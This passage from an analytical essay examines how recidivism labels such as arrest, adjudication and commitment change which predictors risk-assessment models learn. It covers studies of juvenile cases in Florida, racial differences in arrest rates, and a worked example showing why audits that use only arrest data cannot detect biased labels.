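| Youth A | 3 × 0.138 = 0.414 | 3 × 0.074 = 0.222 |
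| Youth B | 90 × (−0.001) = −0.09 | 90 × 0.004 = 0.36 |

The offence model gives A a failure rate about 66% higher than B's, while the adjudication model gives B a rate about 15% higher than A's.

This arithmetic is illustrative, and Caudill and Trulson do not report it as a result. It holds everything else equal and ignores effects that vary over time, although they allowed the effects of detention and two other predictors to change during the follow-up. Youth B is also unusual, because the average stay in detention was under ten days. In the adjudication model, one prior referral counts for about as much as 18 days in detention, so B would need about 56 days to overtake A, and two youths with typical stays would usually keep their order.

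Caudill and Trulson suggest that juvenile courts, which are supposed to act in the child's interests, adjudicate troubled youths in order to get them supervision and help. That would explain the coefficient for depression. It fits less well with the coefficient for suicidal thoughts, which were associated with a lower rate of adjudication. The researchers also had no data on what happened in the courtroom. Delay is another possible cause. Cases took about five months on average, so many late offences had no adjudication before the two years were up. But delay would lower everyone's rate, and it would change the weights only if cases took longer for some kinds of youth than for others.

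They conclude that the date of the offence or the referral is a better measure than the date of adjudication, because it is closer in time to what the young person did. They are surely right about timing, but the offence dates came from the same official files as the referrals, so they exist only for offences that the authorities knew about. The offence and referral models agree almost perfectly, as one would expect when both dates are attached to the same recorded event.

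### Evidence that the definitions are interchangeable

Other research on young people in Florida found much more stability. Siennick, Pupo and colleagues (2024), in *Does Measurement Matter?*, examined 14,537 terms of probation that ended between 2012 and 2016. They modelled several definitions of recidivism jointly to test whether a predictor's coefficient differed between definitions. Recidivism rates depended on the type of official contact and the length of follow-up, but the direction and significance of the predictors' effects were consistent across both, and across sources of data. The main difference was that the predictors were more strongly associated with *commitment*, a court order that places a young person in a residential programme, than with referral or adjudication.

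A risk score used in practice also predicted recidivism under different definitions. Siennick and Pupo (2022), in *Exploring Variation in the Strength of Association*, studied 13,196 residential placements in Florida, where staff had interviewed each young person and filled in a questionnaire. The state's tool turned the answers into a criminal history score and a social history score, and combined the two into four levels of risk. Its developers had validated it against adjudication or conviction within a year. Siennick and Pupo tested it against seven measures, which differed in the event counted as recidivism, the follow-up period and whether they included adult records. The score predicted all seven, and the strength of the association varied only with the event counted. It predicted referral better than adjudication or commitment.

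The larger Florida project supports the same conclusion. Siennick, Casey and colleagues made 544 comparisons of a predictor's effect under two definitions of recidivism, and found no significant difference in 61% of them. About 210 comparisons did show a significant difference, far more than the 27 or so that a 5% threshold would produce by chance if no effects truly differed. But in 79% of those, the two effects were both small or both very small by the usual standards. With more than 100,000 cases, a test can detect differences that would hardly matter in practice. In the project's comparison of young people on probation in Florida and Oregon, no predictor had significant effects in opposite directions in the two states.

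An agency that wants to know whether delinquent friends or a history of running away are risk factors will probably get the same answer from referrals as from adjudications. A state that changes its official measure can keep what it has learned about who is at risk. The findings count against the strong claim that each definition produces an unrelated model.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the question is if a predictor matters or how much it matters. The Florida project concludes that the measures may be largely interchangeable for someone interested in the "presence (versus strength)" of an association, but a risk model depends on strength. The project's coefficients for three marker events, all counted within twelve months and in juvenile records only, show why the distinction matters.

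| Predictor | Referral | Adjudication | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior misdemeanours | 0.247 | 0.235 | 0.183 |
| Prior felonies | 0.141 | 0.160 | 0.287 |
| Male | 0.447 | 0.504 | 0.923 |
| Hispanic (compared with white) | 0.104 | −0.003 | 0.111 |

Prior misdemeanours and prior felonies are positive and significant in all three columns, so a test of direction and significance alone would show no difference between the columns. But misdemeanours have more weight than felonies in predicting referral and less in predicting commitment, and the change in each coefficient between the two outcomes is statistically significant. If two youths are identical except that the first scores a point higher on prior misdemeanours and the second a point higher on prior felonies, a model trained on referrals ranks the first youth higher, while a model trained on commitments ranks the second higher. Siennick,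 Casey and colleagues suggest that agencies may need to tailor scoring systems and cut-offs to the definition they use.

The estimated effect of age depended even more on the label. When the label came from juvenile records alone, each additional year of age at release went with 37% lower odds of a new referral. When the researchers added adult arrests, the figure fell to 6%. Both effects were highly significant. Part of the reason is probably that a 17-year-old soon becomes a legal adult, after which any new arrest goes into a different database. The juvenile file then shows no new referral even if the person was arrested again, so a model trained on that file predicts low risk for older teenagers.

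The composite score explains more of the disagreement. Siennick and Pupo tested one score against different labels, whereas someone building a model needs to know what happens when each label produces its own score. A fixed score ranks people in the same order no matter what it is tested against, so their design could not have detected a change in ranking. Suppose that referrals depended only on a young person's record and commitments only on family circumstances. A score that combined record and family circumstances would predict both labels, but a model trained on either label would use only one of them. Their result shows that one tool can serve several purposes tolerably well, but not whether seven tools, each trained on one measure, would rank individuals similarly.

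The studies also used different predictors. The larger Florida project had no direct measure of five of the seven predictors that shifted in Caudill and Trulson's data: depression, suicidal thoughts, emotional abuse, single-parent homes and days in detention. Results for the predictors they shared are mixed. In both studies, being Hispanic predicted referral more strongly than it predicted adjudication. Prior record lost about half its weight between referral and adjudication in the state Caudill and Trulson studied, but changed little in Florida, where the shift appeared at commitment instead.

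That difference may reflect state practice. Florida runs a centralized juvenile system that emphasizes rehabilitation, and its courts may treat a long record or time in detention differently from courts elsewhere. Practice may also vary within Florida. After adjusting for sex, race and age, the project estimated that differences between counties accounted for about 2% of the variation in referral and 8% of the variation in commitment. Young people may differ between counties in ways those adjustments miss, but the results are consistent with commitment depending more than referral on what local officials do.

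Officials account for only part of the divergence. Judges presumably commit young people for more serious offences, so a model of commitment may give more weight to prior felonies because it partly predicts serious offending. The Florida project found a similar pattern when it separated new adjudications or convictions for misdemeanours from those for felonies. Prior misdemeanours had more weight in predicting a new misdemeanour (0.324, against 0.200 for prior felonies), and prior felonies had more weight in predicting a new felony (0.431, against 0.212 for prior misdemeanours). Even the sign of an effect can depend on the offence. With the other demographic features in the model held constant, Black youths had a higher risk than white youths of a new adjudication or conviction for violence, but a lower risk of one for drug offences.

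Designers who want to predict serious crime should therefore expect, and want, a different model from designers who want to predict any crime. Mixing the two in a single label is a problem. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), which uses data on more than 15,000 felony defendants released before trial in New Mexico, reports that many studies of pretrial rearrest use one label for everything from high-level felonies to petty misdemeanours.

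### Adults

There is less research on adults, but one study closely parallels one of the juvenile findings. *Racial and Ethnic Recidivism Risks* (McGovern, Demuth and Jacoby, 2009) used records of prisoners released in 15 states in 1994. It controlled for legal factors and found that Black people were more likely than white people to be rearrested, reconvicted and sentenced to prison again. Hispanic people were more likely than white people to be rearrested and sentenced to prison again, but no more likely to be reconvicted. Hispanic ethnicity, or anything correlated with it, would therefore raise the predicted risk in a model trained on arrests but not in one trained on convictions.

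McGovern and colleagues infer that some of the arrests of Hispanic people may have been unfounded. That is plausible, but prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people, so the figures don't prove it. A significant difference in one outcome and an insignificant difference in another also don't prove that the two effects differ. Siennick and Pupo point out that two earlier studies of juveniles compared effects on rearrest and readjudication without testing whether they differed. Caudill and Trulson and the Florida project did run that test in their studies of juveniles, and both found that Hispanic ethnicity predicted referral more strongly than adjudication. Three separate sets of records show a similar pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

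Brian Oliver's *Recidivism: A Multi-Level Explanation* (2011), a dissertation that also used the 1994 releases, separately modelled rearrest, reconviction among those rearrested, and reimprisonment among those reconvicted. This comes close to estimating the second factor in the equation at the start of the section. Oliver asked whether nine characteristics, including age, prior arrests and time served, could explain why the states' rates differed. They helped explain the differences for some forms of recidivism, but the results for reconviction among those rearrested were inconclusive. It therefore remains possible that an arrest is more likely to become a conviction in some states than in others for reasons unrelated to the person arrested.

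Counting technical violations as recidivism can change which factors predict it. Oliveira, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Recidivism Among Violent Offenders*, describe a 2023 study of people released after serving time for homicide. An index of social disadvantage predicted both new crimes and technical violations. An index of mental illness predicted only technical violations, though personality disorders, considered separately, were associated with new crimes. A model trained on a label that combines new crimes and violations could therefore give higher scores to people with mental illnesses because they have trouble meeting the conditions of parole. In their own data on 38,097 people released after violent offences, Oliveira and colleagues found that both psychological and social indices were linked to recidivism, so the difference between the two indices may not extend to violent offenders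 in general.

The juvenile data offer some support for the distinction. In Oregon, being male more than doubled the odds of a new felony adjudication or conviction within three years, but had no detectable relation to having parole revoked. A history of neglect predicted revocation but not new felonies. Only parolees can have parole revoked, so the two models covered different groups. The Florida comparison used the same youths for both outcomes. There, a history of running away and having a family member who had been in prison predicted technical violations more strongly than new charges. Running away may predict technical violations because a young person who leaves home without permission has probably breached the conditions of supervision.

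### Measuring how many people move

Caudill and Trulson, like the Florida researchers, compared coefficients rather than how their models would rank people. Coefficients show that reversals in ranking are possible, but not how many people they affect. To find out, one would train a separate model on each label, score the same people with each model and compare the rankings. Another team could try this with the Florida data, which Siennick (2025) deposited in a research archive.

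Comparing models trained on different labels requires a baseline, because two models can disagree about individuals even when they share a label. Many models of the same data can be about equally accurate yet give the same person different scores, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, a risk assessment system that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009. If a model trained on arrests and a model trained on convictions disagree about 15% of people, but two equally accurate models trained on arrests disagree about 12%, the choice of label explains little of the disagreement.

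The comparison should also reflect how an agency will use the scores. A treatment programme with 100 places admits only the 100 people ranked highest, so changes in order further down the list don't affect who is selected. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) provides a framework for cases where resources limit how many people can be selected and designers could reasonably predict any of several outcomes. In this framework, if models trained on different outcomes are about equally useful for the task, designers can choose among them on other grounds, such as fairness.

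That argument requires a way to tell whether the models are equally useful, and their accuracy on their own labels can't show this. Siennick and Pupo's score predicted referral best, but this doesn't make referral the best measure of reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes how designers can train only on outcomes for which they have plenty of data, even though those may be poor substitutes for what the decision should rest on. They may therefore have to choose between a model that predicts its label accurately and a label that is closer to the purpose of the decision.

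### What agreement leaves open

Even if someone ran the test in Florida and found that models trained on arrests, convictions and prison sentences ranked everyone in the same order, all of them might still fail to rank people by their risk of reoffending. Imagine two groups in which 40% of people commit a new crime. Police arrest only offenders, half of them in one group and a quarter in the other. In each group, courts convict half of those arrested and imprison half of those convicted.

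| | Reoffend | Arrested | Convicted | Imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

All three labels make Group 1 look twice as risky as Group 2, and all three are wrong by the same factor. They agree because every conviction and prison sentence in the table depends on an arrest, so their agreement shows that the labels are reliable, not that they are valid.

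Disagreement between labels is more informative than agreement. If two labels for the same intended concept rank people in different orders, at least one ranking must be wrong about that concept, though we can't tell which from the official records alone.

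## How policing enters a model trained on arrests

Like the chance of conviction, the chance of arrest is a product of two factors. If we leave wrongful arrests aside for now, everyone whom police arrest for a new offence has committed one, so among people with features x:

P(arrest | x) = P(offence | x) × P(arrest | offence, x)

The first factor describes what people do. The second is the chance that police arrest someone who has offended, which depends on whether anyone reports the crime, where officers patrol and how hard detectives look for a suspect.

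A model trained on arrests estimates the probability that a person offends multiplied by the probability that police arrest them if they do, because training moves its score toward the expected label and the label records only arrests. Suppose 60% of one group offend and police arrest 30% of the offenders, while 30% of another group offend and police arrest 60% of them. In both groups, 18 of every 100 people are labeled 1 in the training data. No algorithm can determine from those labels that people in the first group are twice as likely to offend.

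Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a feature's effects on offending and on the chance of arrest add together. If living on a busy patrol route raises an offender's chance of arrest by 50% but is unrelated to offending, it has the same effect on the labels as a feature that raises offending by 50%. The effects can also cancel. If one group offends twice as often as another but police catch half as large a share of its offenders, the labels show no difference between the groups.

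Uneven policing distorts a yes-or-no arrest label most for people who offend rarely. If each offence leads to arrest with probability q, independently of the others, someone who commits n offences has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of at least one arrest. Someone who commits one offence is therefore twice as likely to be arrested if q is 40% as if it is 20%. For someone who commits ten, the chances are 99% and 89%, a relative difference of only about 11%.

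### Wrongful arrests and missing outcomes

Police also arrest people who have done nothing. Write p(x) for the chance of offending, s(x) for the chance that police arrest an offender and w(x) for the chance that they arrest someone who has not offended. Then:

P(arrest | x) = p(x) · s(x) + (1 − p(x)) · w(x)

The added term matters most where few people offend. Suppose that in each of two districts 10% of people offend and police arrest 30% of offenders, but police arrest 1% of innocent people in the first district and 3% in the second. The arrest rates are 3.9% and 5.7%, so the second district looks almost 50% more dangerous. If 60% of people offended in both districts, the rates would be 18.4% and 19.2%. The size of w(x) in practice is hard to estimate. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) could not identify wrongful arrests in police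 data, and they cite evidence that such arrests may be a considerable share of the total even for the most serious crimes.

Some people have no label. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether police would have arrested that person again if released. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which a decision that depends partly on risk determines whose outcomes the data contain. Researchers can therefore evaluate risk tools only on people who were free to reoffend. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) lists this problem among the standing objections to such tools.

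A model trained on released defendants learns P(arrest | x, released), the arrest rate among people with file x whom judges chose to release. This can differ from P(arrest | x), the rate if everyone with that file were released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical files, and 50 of them have threatened a witness, which the files don't mention. If all 100 went free, police would arrest 30 of those who made threats and 10 of the others, or 40% overall. The judge instead detains 40 of the people who made threats and releases everyone else. Police then arrest 6 of the 10 released people who made threats and 10 of the other 50. The model learns a risk of 16 out of 60, or 27%, for everyone with that file. If the developer counted each detained person as not arrested, the figure would be 16%. Both figures would be too low in a county whose judges released everyone, where 40% of the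 same kind of people would be arrested.

The difficulty disappears if judges rely only on features in the file and release at least some people with every combination of those features. Releasing people at random would also solve it. But the outcome measured would still be arrest, so even perfect data on everyone would leave the two factors multiplied together.

### Violent crime

To estimate the chance of arrest, a researcher needs records of crimes both with and without an arrest. Police forces send the FBI such records through the National Incident-Based Reporting System, often with a description of the offender. Fogliato and colleagues used reports from 2007 to 2016 in 16 states. They kept incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. This left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three-quarters of them simple assaults. The table shows the share of incidents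 that ended in an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested a larger share of white offenders in every category, the opposite of what we would expect if officers were simply quicker to arrest Black people. Much of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide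 rate for Black offenders. Detroit lowered Michigan's rate for Black offenders in the same way.

Geography does not fully explain the gap. In South Carolina, the gap was large both in the main cities and in the areas around them. Across the 16 states, the gap within a state averaged 11 percentage points for robbery, 6 for each kind of assault and 2 for rape and murder.

Fogliato and colleagues then used logistic regression to control for the victim's age, sex and race, the use of weapons, the police force's size and other circumstances. For robbery, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders. For assaults the difference was close to zero, and for rape and murder it was not statistically significant. The researchers also gave more weight to different kinds of incident, which should not change the estimates if the model is correct. The estimates did change, and some switched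 sign. When the victim was white, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested, but the association was weaker or negative when the victim was Black. A developer therefore cannot measure a single effect of race on arrest and subtract it.

They offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Local recording practices could also contribute. For instance, if a force fails to submit incidents that led to no arrest, its arrest rate will look too high. The data cannot separate these causes.

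For a risk model, the size of the variation matters more than its cause. If a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each commit one simple assault that the police learn about, their expected labels at the rates above are 0.26 and 0.54 respectively. A model that includes the city gives the Nashville man about twice the score. A model that omits the city will still tend to underestimate the risk for people whose other features are common in Memphis. Arrest rates also vary by type of crime. On average across the states, 29% of reported rapes led to an arrest, compared with 63% of aggravated assaults, so a model trained on arrests can underestimate the risk that a sex offender will commit another crime.

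These rates also leave out crimes that police never hear about. The second factor is the chance that police learn of an offence multiplied by the chance that they then make an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues cite a national survey in which victims said that police had learned of about two in five violent crimes in 2019. If that share held for simple assaults in both cities, the chance of arrest per assault would be about 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville.

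### Whether arrests for violence are a fair record

In 2018, Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein argued that arrests for violent offences could serve as an almost racially unbiased record of who commits them. Fogliato and colleagues summarize the usual evidence for this view. The racial mix of violent offenders whom victims describe roughly matches that of people arrested. Where studies find a racial difference in offenders' arrest rates, the rate is often lower for Black offenders. Police also have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

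This is good evidence against the claim that police create the racial difference in arrests for violence. Beck and Blumstein wanted to explain the racial composition of state prisons, and a match between group totals is enough for that purpose. Fogliato and colleagues reply that a risk model needs arrest to be equally likely for every offender, and that equal average rates do not ensure this.

The racial makeup of the people arrested can match that of offenders even when an offender's chance of arrest depends on the city. In a hypothetical example, two cities each have 100 Black and 100 white offenders. Police arrest 30% of each group in one city and 60% in the other. Half of the offenders and half of the people arrested are Black, but an offender in the second city is twice as likely to receive a label of 1. Opposite errors can also produce a match. Crimes with Black victims are generally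 more likely to reach the police, and police in these data were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black. Since most violent crime is between people of the same race, these two differences could partly offset each other in the totals.

Arrests for violence may therefore be a reasonable basis for comparing racial groups nationally but a poor one for ranking individuals. Using violent rearrest as the label, as several recent evaluations of risk tools have done, avoids the worst problems of drug and traffic arrests but keeps the large differences between cities and types of crime.

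### Drug crime

A drug sale usually has no victim who calls the police. Officers have to go looking for it, so the chance of arrest depends heavily on where they look and for which drug. *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett 2004) examined arrests in the city from January 1999 to April 2001 for delivering heroin, cocaine, methamphetamine or ecstasy. The report was written for public defenders who were challenging their clients' arrests in court. Among people arrested in undercover purchases and other planned operations, 64.2% were Black and 17.6% were white, while the city's population was 8.4% Black.

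The benchmark came mainly from a 2002 survey at the city's needle exchanges, in which drug users reported the race of the person who had supplied each drug. The supplier was white in 51.4% of transactions involving heroin, methamphetamine or cocaine of an unspecified form, and Black in 14.5%. Observers who spent 100 hours watching two open-air markets found that buyers and sellers tended to be of the same race. Most of the city's users of these drugs were white, so this fits the survey.

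The 64.2% arrest figure and the 14.5% survey figure are not directly comparable, because the survey figure leaves out transactions that users identified as crack cocaine. Crack accounted for over 74% of the arrests, and 79% of the people arrested for delivering it were Black, so about nine in ten of the Black people arrested were arrested over crack. People who inject drugs are also a poor sample of crack buyers. Only about 47% of the people exchanging needles completed the survey, and Black people were less likely to complete it than white people.

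A fairer comparison is between crack's share of arrests and its share of outdoor drug transactions. Beckett estimated that crack made up about a third of those transactions, and its share of arrests was more than twice as large. Black people were also overrepresented in arrests for delivering heroin, though the survey put their share of heroin suppliers at 7.3%. *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006), the journal version of the research, attributes the disparity to the focus on crack, the priority police gave to outdoor sales and the concentration of officers in racially mixed parts of the city. It found that neither crime rates nor calls for police help explained these choices. A follow-up to the first report, also titled *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, puts the Black share of delivery arrests at 67% in 2005 and 2006.

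Other criminologists dispute the explanation. They compared drug arrests with emergency calls about drugs, and by that standard Black people were not overrepresented among those arrested in the two markets they examined. On this view, officers went where residents asked them to go. The disagreement matters more for judging the police than for training a model. Emergency calls reflect the drug dealing that people see and complain about. If police follow the calls, someone who sells crack on a street corner is still more likely to be arrested than someone who sells heroin in an apartment, and the labels will make the first person look more likely to sell drugs.

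Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested for assault and robbery in the 16 states, but more likely to be arrested for selling drugs in Seattle. A label that counts any new arrest combines these offenses, so its overall error for a group depends on which crimes the group's members commit and where they live.

### Matching people on crimes instead of arrests

Policing affects a model's features as well as its label, because most risk tools use a person's criminal record to predict future crime. Zilka and colleagues tried to measure this effect in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They took 10,000 people from the county's criminal records for 1992 to 2012 and calculated their scores on four existing tools, none of which uses race as an input.

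They first matched Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. The tools look nearly neutral by this comparison, with Black people's scores higher on average by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range.

They then estimated how many crimes had been committed by dividing the number of arrests by the chance of arrest. For example, 100 arrests imply 2,000 crimes if 5% of crimes lead to an arrest, but only 1,000 if 10% do. The chances of arrest came from two national surveys, one that asks people about their own drug use, drug selling and drunk driving, and one that asks victims about other crimes. Since people with no arrest record committed some of these crimes, the researchers assigned only a portion to the people in their data. They distributed these crimes at random among people of the same age group, sex and race, with more going to those with more arrests.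 Finally, they matched Black and white people again, this time on total crimes.

| Tool | Gap when matched on arrests | Gap when matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

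The gap grows because Black men in the surveys were more likely than white men to be arrested for the drug use, drug selling or drunk driving they reported. A Black man will therefore tend to have more arrests, and so a higher score, than a white man who has committed the same number of these crimes. The Public Safety Assessment's violence score shows a smaller gap than its general score, probably because it excludes most drug and driving offences.

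No one observed the added crimes, so the second column is an estimate of how large the effect could be. Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to one county and had no data on how unrecorded crimes are distributed among people with different arrest records. When they varied their assumptions about this distribution, the gap between Black and white people remained. The results for Hispanic people changed considerably, and the researchers regard them as unreliable. The more secure finding is that matching people on arrests can hide a difference that arrests have caused.

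### When an informative feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if police treat neighbourhoods differently, adding neighbourhood to a model's inputs can increase the resulting bias rather than help correct for it.

Suppose two people have three arrests each. The first lives in a heavily policed area, where 30% of offences lead to an arrest, and the second in a lightly policed area, where 10% do. The first has probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 30. Suppose also that the neighbourhood has no influence on behaviour, that the average person in both areas commits 20 offences in a period, and that each person's number of offences moves halfway back toward that average in the next period. The first person then commits 15 offences and the second 25, so we would expect 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 arrests for the first and 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 for the second.

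The person in the heavily policed area will therefore commit fewer crimes than the other person but have more arrests. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score. A model that also uses the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area, but anyone who reads its score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that this person will commit more crimes.

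The general theorem compares two models trained on the label Y′. One uses features X and predicts f(X) = E[Y′ | X]. The other uses X and an additional feature Z, and predicts g(X, Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]. If g and the true outcome Y have negative or zero covariance among people with the same X, then the model without Z predicts Y at least as well, as measured by squared error.

A short derivation shows why. Let D = g − f be the adjustment that the model makes when it learns Z. Among people with the same X, these adjustments average to zero. Expanding the square gives:

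E[(g − Y)²] − E[(f − Y)²] = E[D²] − 2 E[D · Y]

E[D²] measures how much Z moves the predictions and is never negative. E[D · Y] is the average covariance between those movements and the true outcome. Movements that go the wrong way or have no relation to the outcome can only add error. Even if they go the right way, the feature reduces error only if E[D · Y] is more than half of E[D²].

When g is linear in Z, the condition becomes a rule that excludes a feature if, given the other features, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. In the example, among people with equal records, living in a heavily policed area is associated with more future arrests but fewer future crimes, so the rule excludes it.

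#### A worked example

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a linear model of five quantities: the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood (Z), past and future behaviour (B₀ and B₁), and past and future arrests (A₀ and A₁). Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The equations for the past are:

B₀ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise

The equations for the future have the same form. The number α is the effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, β is the effect of the neighbourhood on behaviour, and δ is how far behaviour persists for reasons other than the neighbourhood. With α = γ = δ = 0.4 and β = 0, the neighbourhood affects arrests but not behaviour.

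To find the correlation between two quantities, multiply the coefficients along each path that connects them and add up the paths:

- Policing and arrests, past or future: 0.4
- Past arrests and future arrests: 0.4 × 0.4 through the neighbourhood, plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 through behaviour, which makes 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224
- Past arrests and future behaviour: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Policing and future behaviour: 0

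If a model's only feature is past arrests, A₀, its best prediction of future arrests is 0.224 × A₀. Multiplying A₀ by a positive constant does not change its correlations, so the prediction, like A₀ itself, has a correlation of 0.22 with future arrests and 0.16 with future behaviour.

With both features, the standard formulas for regression on two correlated predictors give these weights:

Weight on past arrests = (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.076

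Weight on neighbourhood = (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.370

The variance of the new prediction is 0.076 × 0.224 + 0.370 × 0.4 = 0.165, so its standard deviation is 0.406. For a least-squares prediction of a variable with variance 1, the prediction's standard deviation equals its correlation with that variable. Its covariance with future behaviour is 0.076 × 0.16 + 0.370 × 0 = 0.012, and dividing by 0.406 gives a correlation of 0.03.

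| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with future arrests | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with future behaviour | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Mean squared error in predicting behaviour | 0.98 | 1.14 |

A developer who has only arrest records sees the correlation nearly double when neighbourhood is added, and keeps it in the model. But the larger model predicts behaviour less accurately than giving everyone the average score, which would have an error of 1.00.

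Knowing the neighbourhood does help predict behaviour. If the model were trained on behaviour itself, the same formulas would give past arrests a weight of 0.190 and the neighbourhood a weight of −0.076. The model would lower the scores of people in heavily policed areas to allow for how easily they get an arrest record, and the scores' correlation with behaviour would rise from 0.16 to 0.17. Training on arrests instead gives the neighbourhood a large positive weight.

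#### How far the result reaches

The example depends on the assumption that the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour. If β is larger, people in heavily policed areas do offend more, and knowing the neighbourhood begins to help predict behaviour. With the other numbers unchanged, the sign rule applies only while β is below about 0.09. The smaller model correlates better with behaviour until β reaches about 0.28, and above that the larger model does.

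Arrest records cannot show which side of that line a real city is on. A developer can calculate a feature's correlation with future arrests but not with future crime, because that depends on behaviour nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They had records of rearrest but had to simulate reoffending, under a range of assumptions about how it varied between high-policing areas and others. Leaving out the area gave better predictions of reoffending if people arrested in high-policing areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, while including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The researchers found the same kind of harm from extra features in health data, where the cost of care was the label for medical need.

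The result also doesn't justify preferring small models in general. Extra features still help when the label contains only random noise. They also help rank people correctly if police arrest the same share of offenders everywhere, because every score is then too low by the same factor.

Leaving out the neighbourhood does not remove policing from the score either. In the worked example, 0.16 of the 0.224 correlation between past and future arrests comes from living in the same neighbourhood in both periods, and 0.064 comes from persistent behaviour. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's apparent ability to predict arrests is due to policing. Its scores still have a correlation of 0.4 with the level of policing, even though people in heavily policed areas in the example are no more likely to commit crimes than anyone else.

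## Why audits that use only the training label miss the substitution

A developer who suspects that policing has shaped a risk score will probably start with the file that trained the model. Developers usually keep some people's records out of training, then compare the model's scores for those people with what happened to them. But in a recidivism file, the only record of what happened is the arrest column, so an audit that relies on it cannot detect that arrest has replaced reoffending.

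### The argument

An auditor who has only the training file can work with the features, the labels and the model's scores, which depend only on the features and labels. Different combinations of behaviour and policing can produce the same features and labels. Any calculation on the file would then give the same result for each combination, so the auditor cannot determine from the file which one produced it.

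Suppose police rearrest 40% of released prisoners in a heavily policed area and 20% in a lightly policed one. If we ignore wrongful arrests, both columns of this table fit those rates.

| | Even policing | Uneven policing |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area: share who offend | 50% | 50% |
| Heavily policed area: share of offenders caught | 80% | 80% |
| **Heavily policed area: rearrest rate** | **40%** | **40%** |
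| Lightly policed area: share who offend | 25% | 50% |
| Lightly policed area: share of offenders caught | 80% | 40% |
| **Lightly policed area: rearrest rate** | **20%** | **20%** |

In the even-policing column, the heavily policed area has more officers because it has more crime, and police catch the same share of offenders in both areas. A model that scores people at 0.40 in that area and 0.20 in the other therefore ranks them correctly. In the uneven-policing column, people in both areas are equally likely to offend, so the same scores match arrest rates but are wrong about offending. With 1,000 people in each area, the auditor would expect 400 and 200 arrests in either case, and a larger file would not help show which column is correct.

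Many other combinations also fit. If r(x) is the rearrest rate among people with features x, the chance s(x) that police catch an offender can be anything from r(x) to 1, and the share who offend is r(x)/s(x). Offending could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% in the heavily policed area and from 20% to 100% in the other. Either area could have the higher rate. For example, the rearrest rates would be the same if 60% of people in the lightly policed area offended and police caught a third of them, while 50% offended in the heavily policed area and police caught 80% of them. Wrongful arrests would remove the lower limits too, since any rate of offending would fit if police arrested 40% of people in one area and 20% in the other regardless of what they had done.

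Adding columns such as age or prior arrests to the file doesn't solve the problem. They divide people into smaller groups, but each group's arrest rate is still the product of two unknown numbers, the rate of offending and the chance that offending leads to arrest. A new column helps only if it contains evidence of offending that didn't come from arrests, which would give the auditor a second measure.

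### The common checks

Suppose the two areas have equal populations and the model's only feature is the area. A model without that feature gives everyone the average score, 0.30. The table shows each model's mean squared error against arrests and against offending.

| | Even policing | Uneven policing |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests, model with area | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Arrests, model without area | 0.21 | 0.21 |
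| Offending, model with area | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Offending, model without area | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The auditor can calculate only the top two rows of the table. *Held-out accuracy*, the model's accuracy on data kept out of training, is the same in both columns, although the model predicts offending much less well under uneven policing. Held-out data is a good test of whether a model has merely memorized its training data, but it comes from the same police records, so it omits the same crimes.

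*Feature importance* is often measured by how much the error grows when a feature is removed. Removing the area raises the error on arrests from 0.20 to 0.21 in both columns, so the area looks useful. It helps predict offending under even policing, but it makes those predictions worse under uneven policing, as in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' example. Changing a feature and checking the score shows whether a model uses the feature, but not whether the feature predicts arrest because of how people behave or because of how police work.

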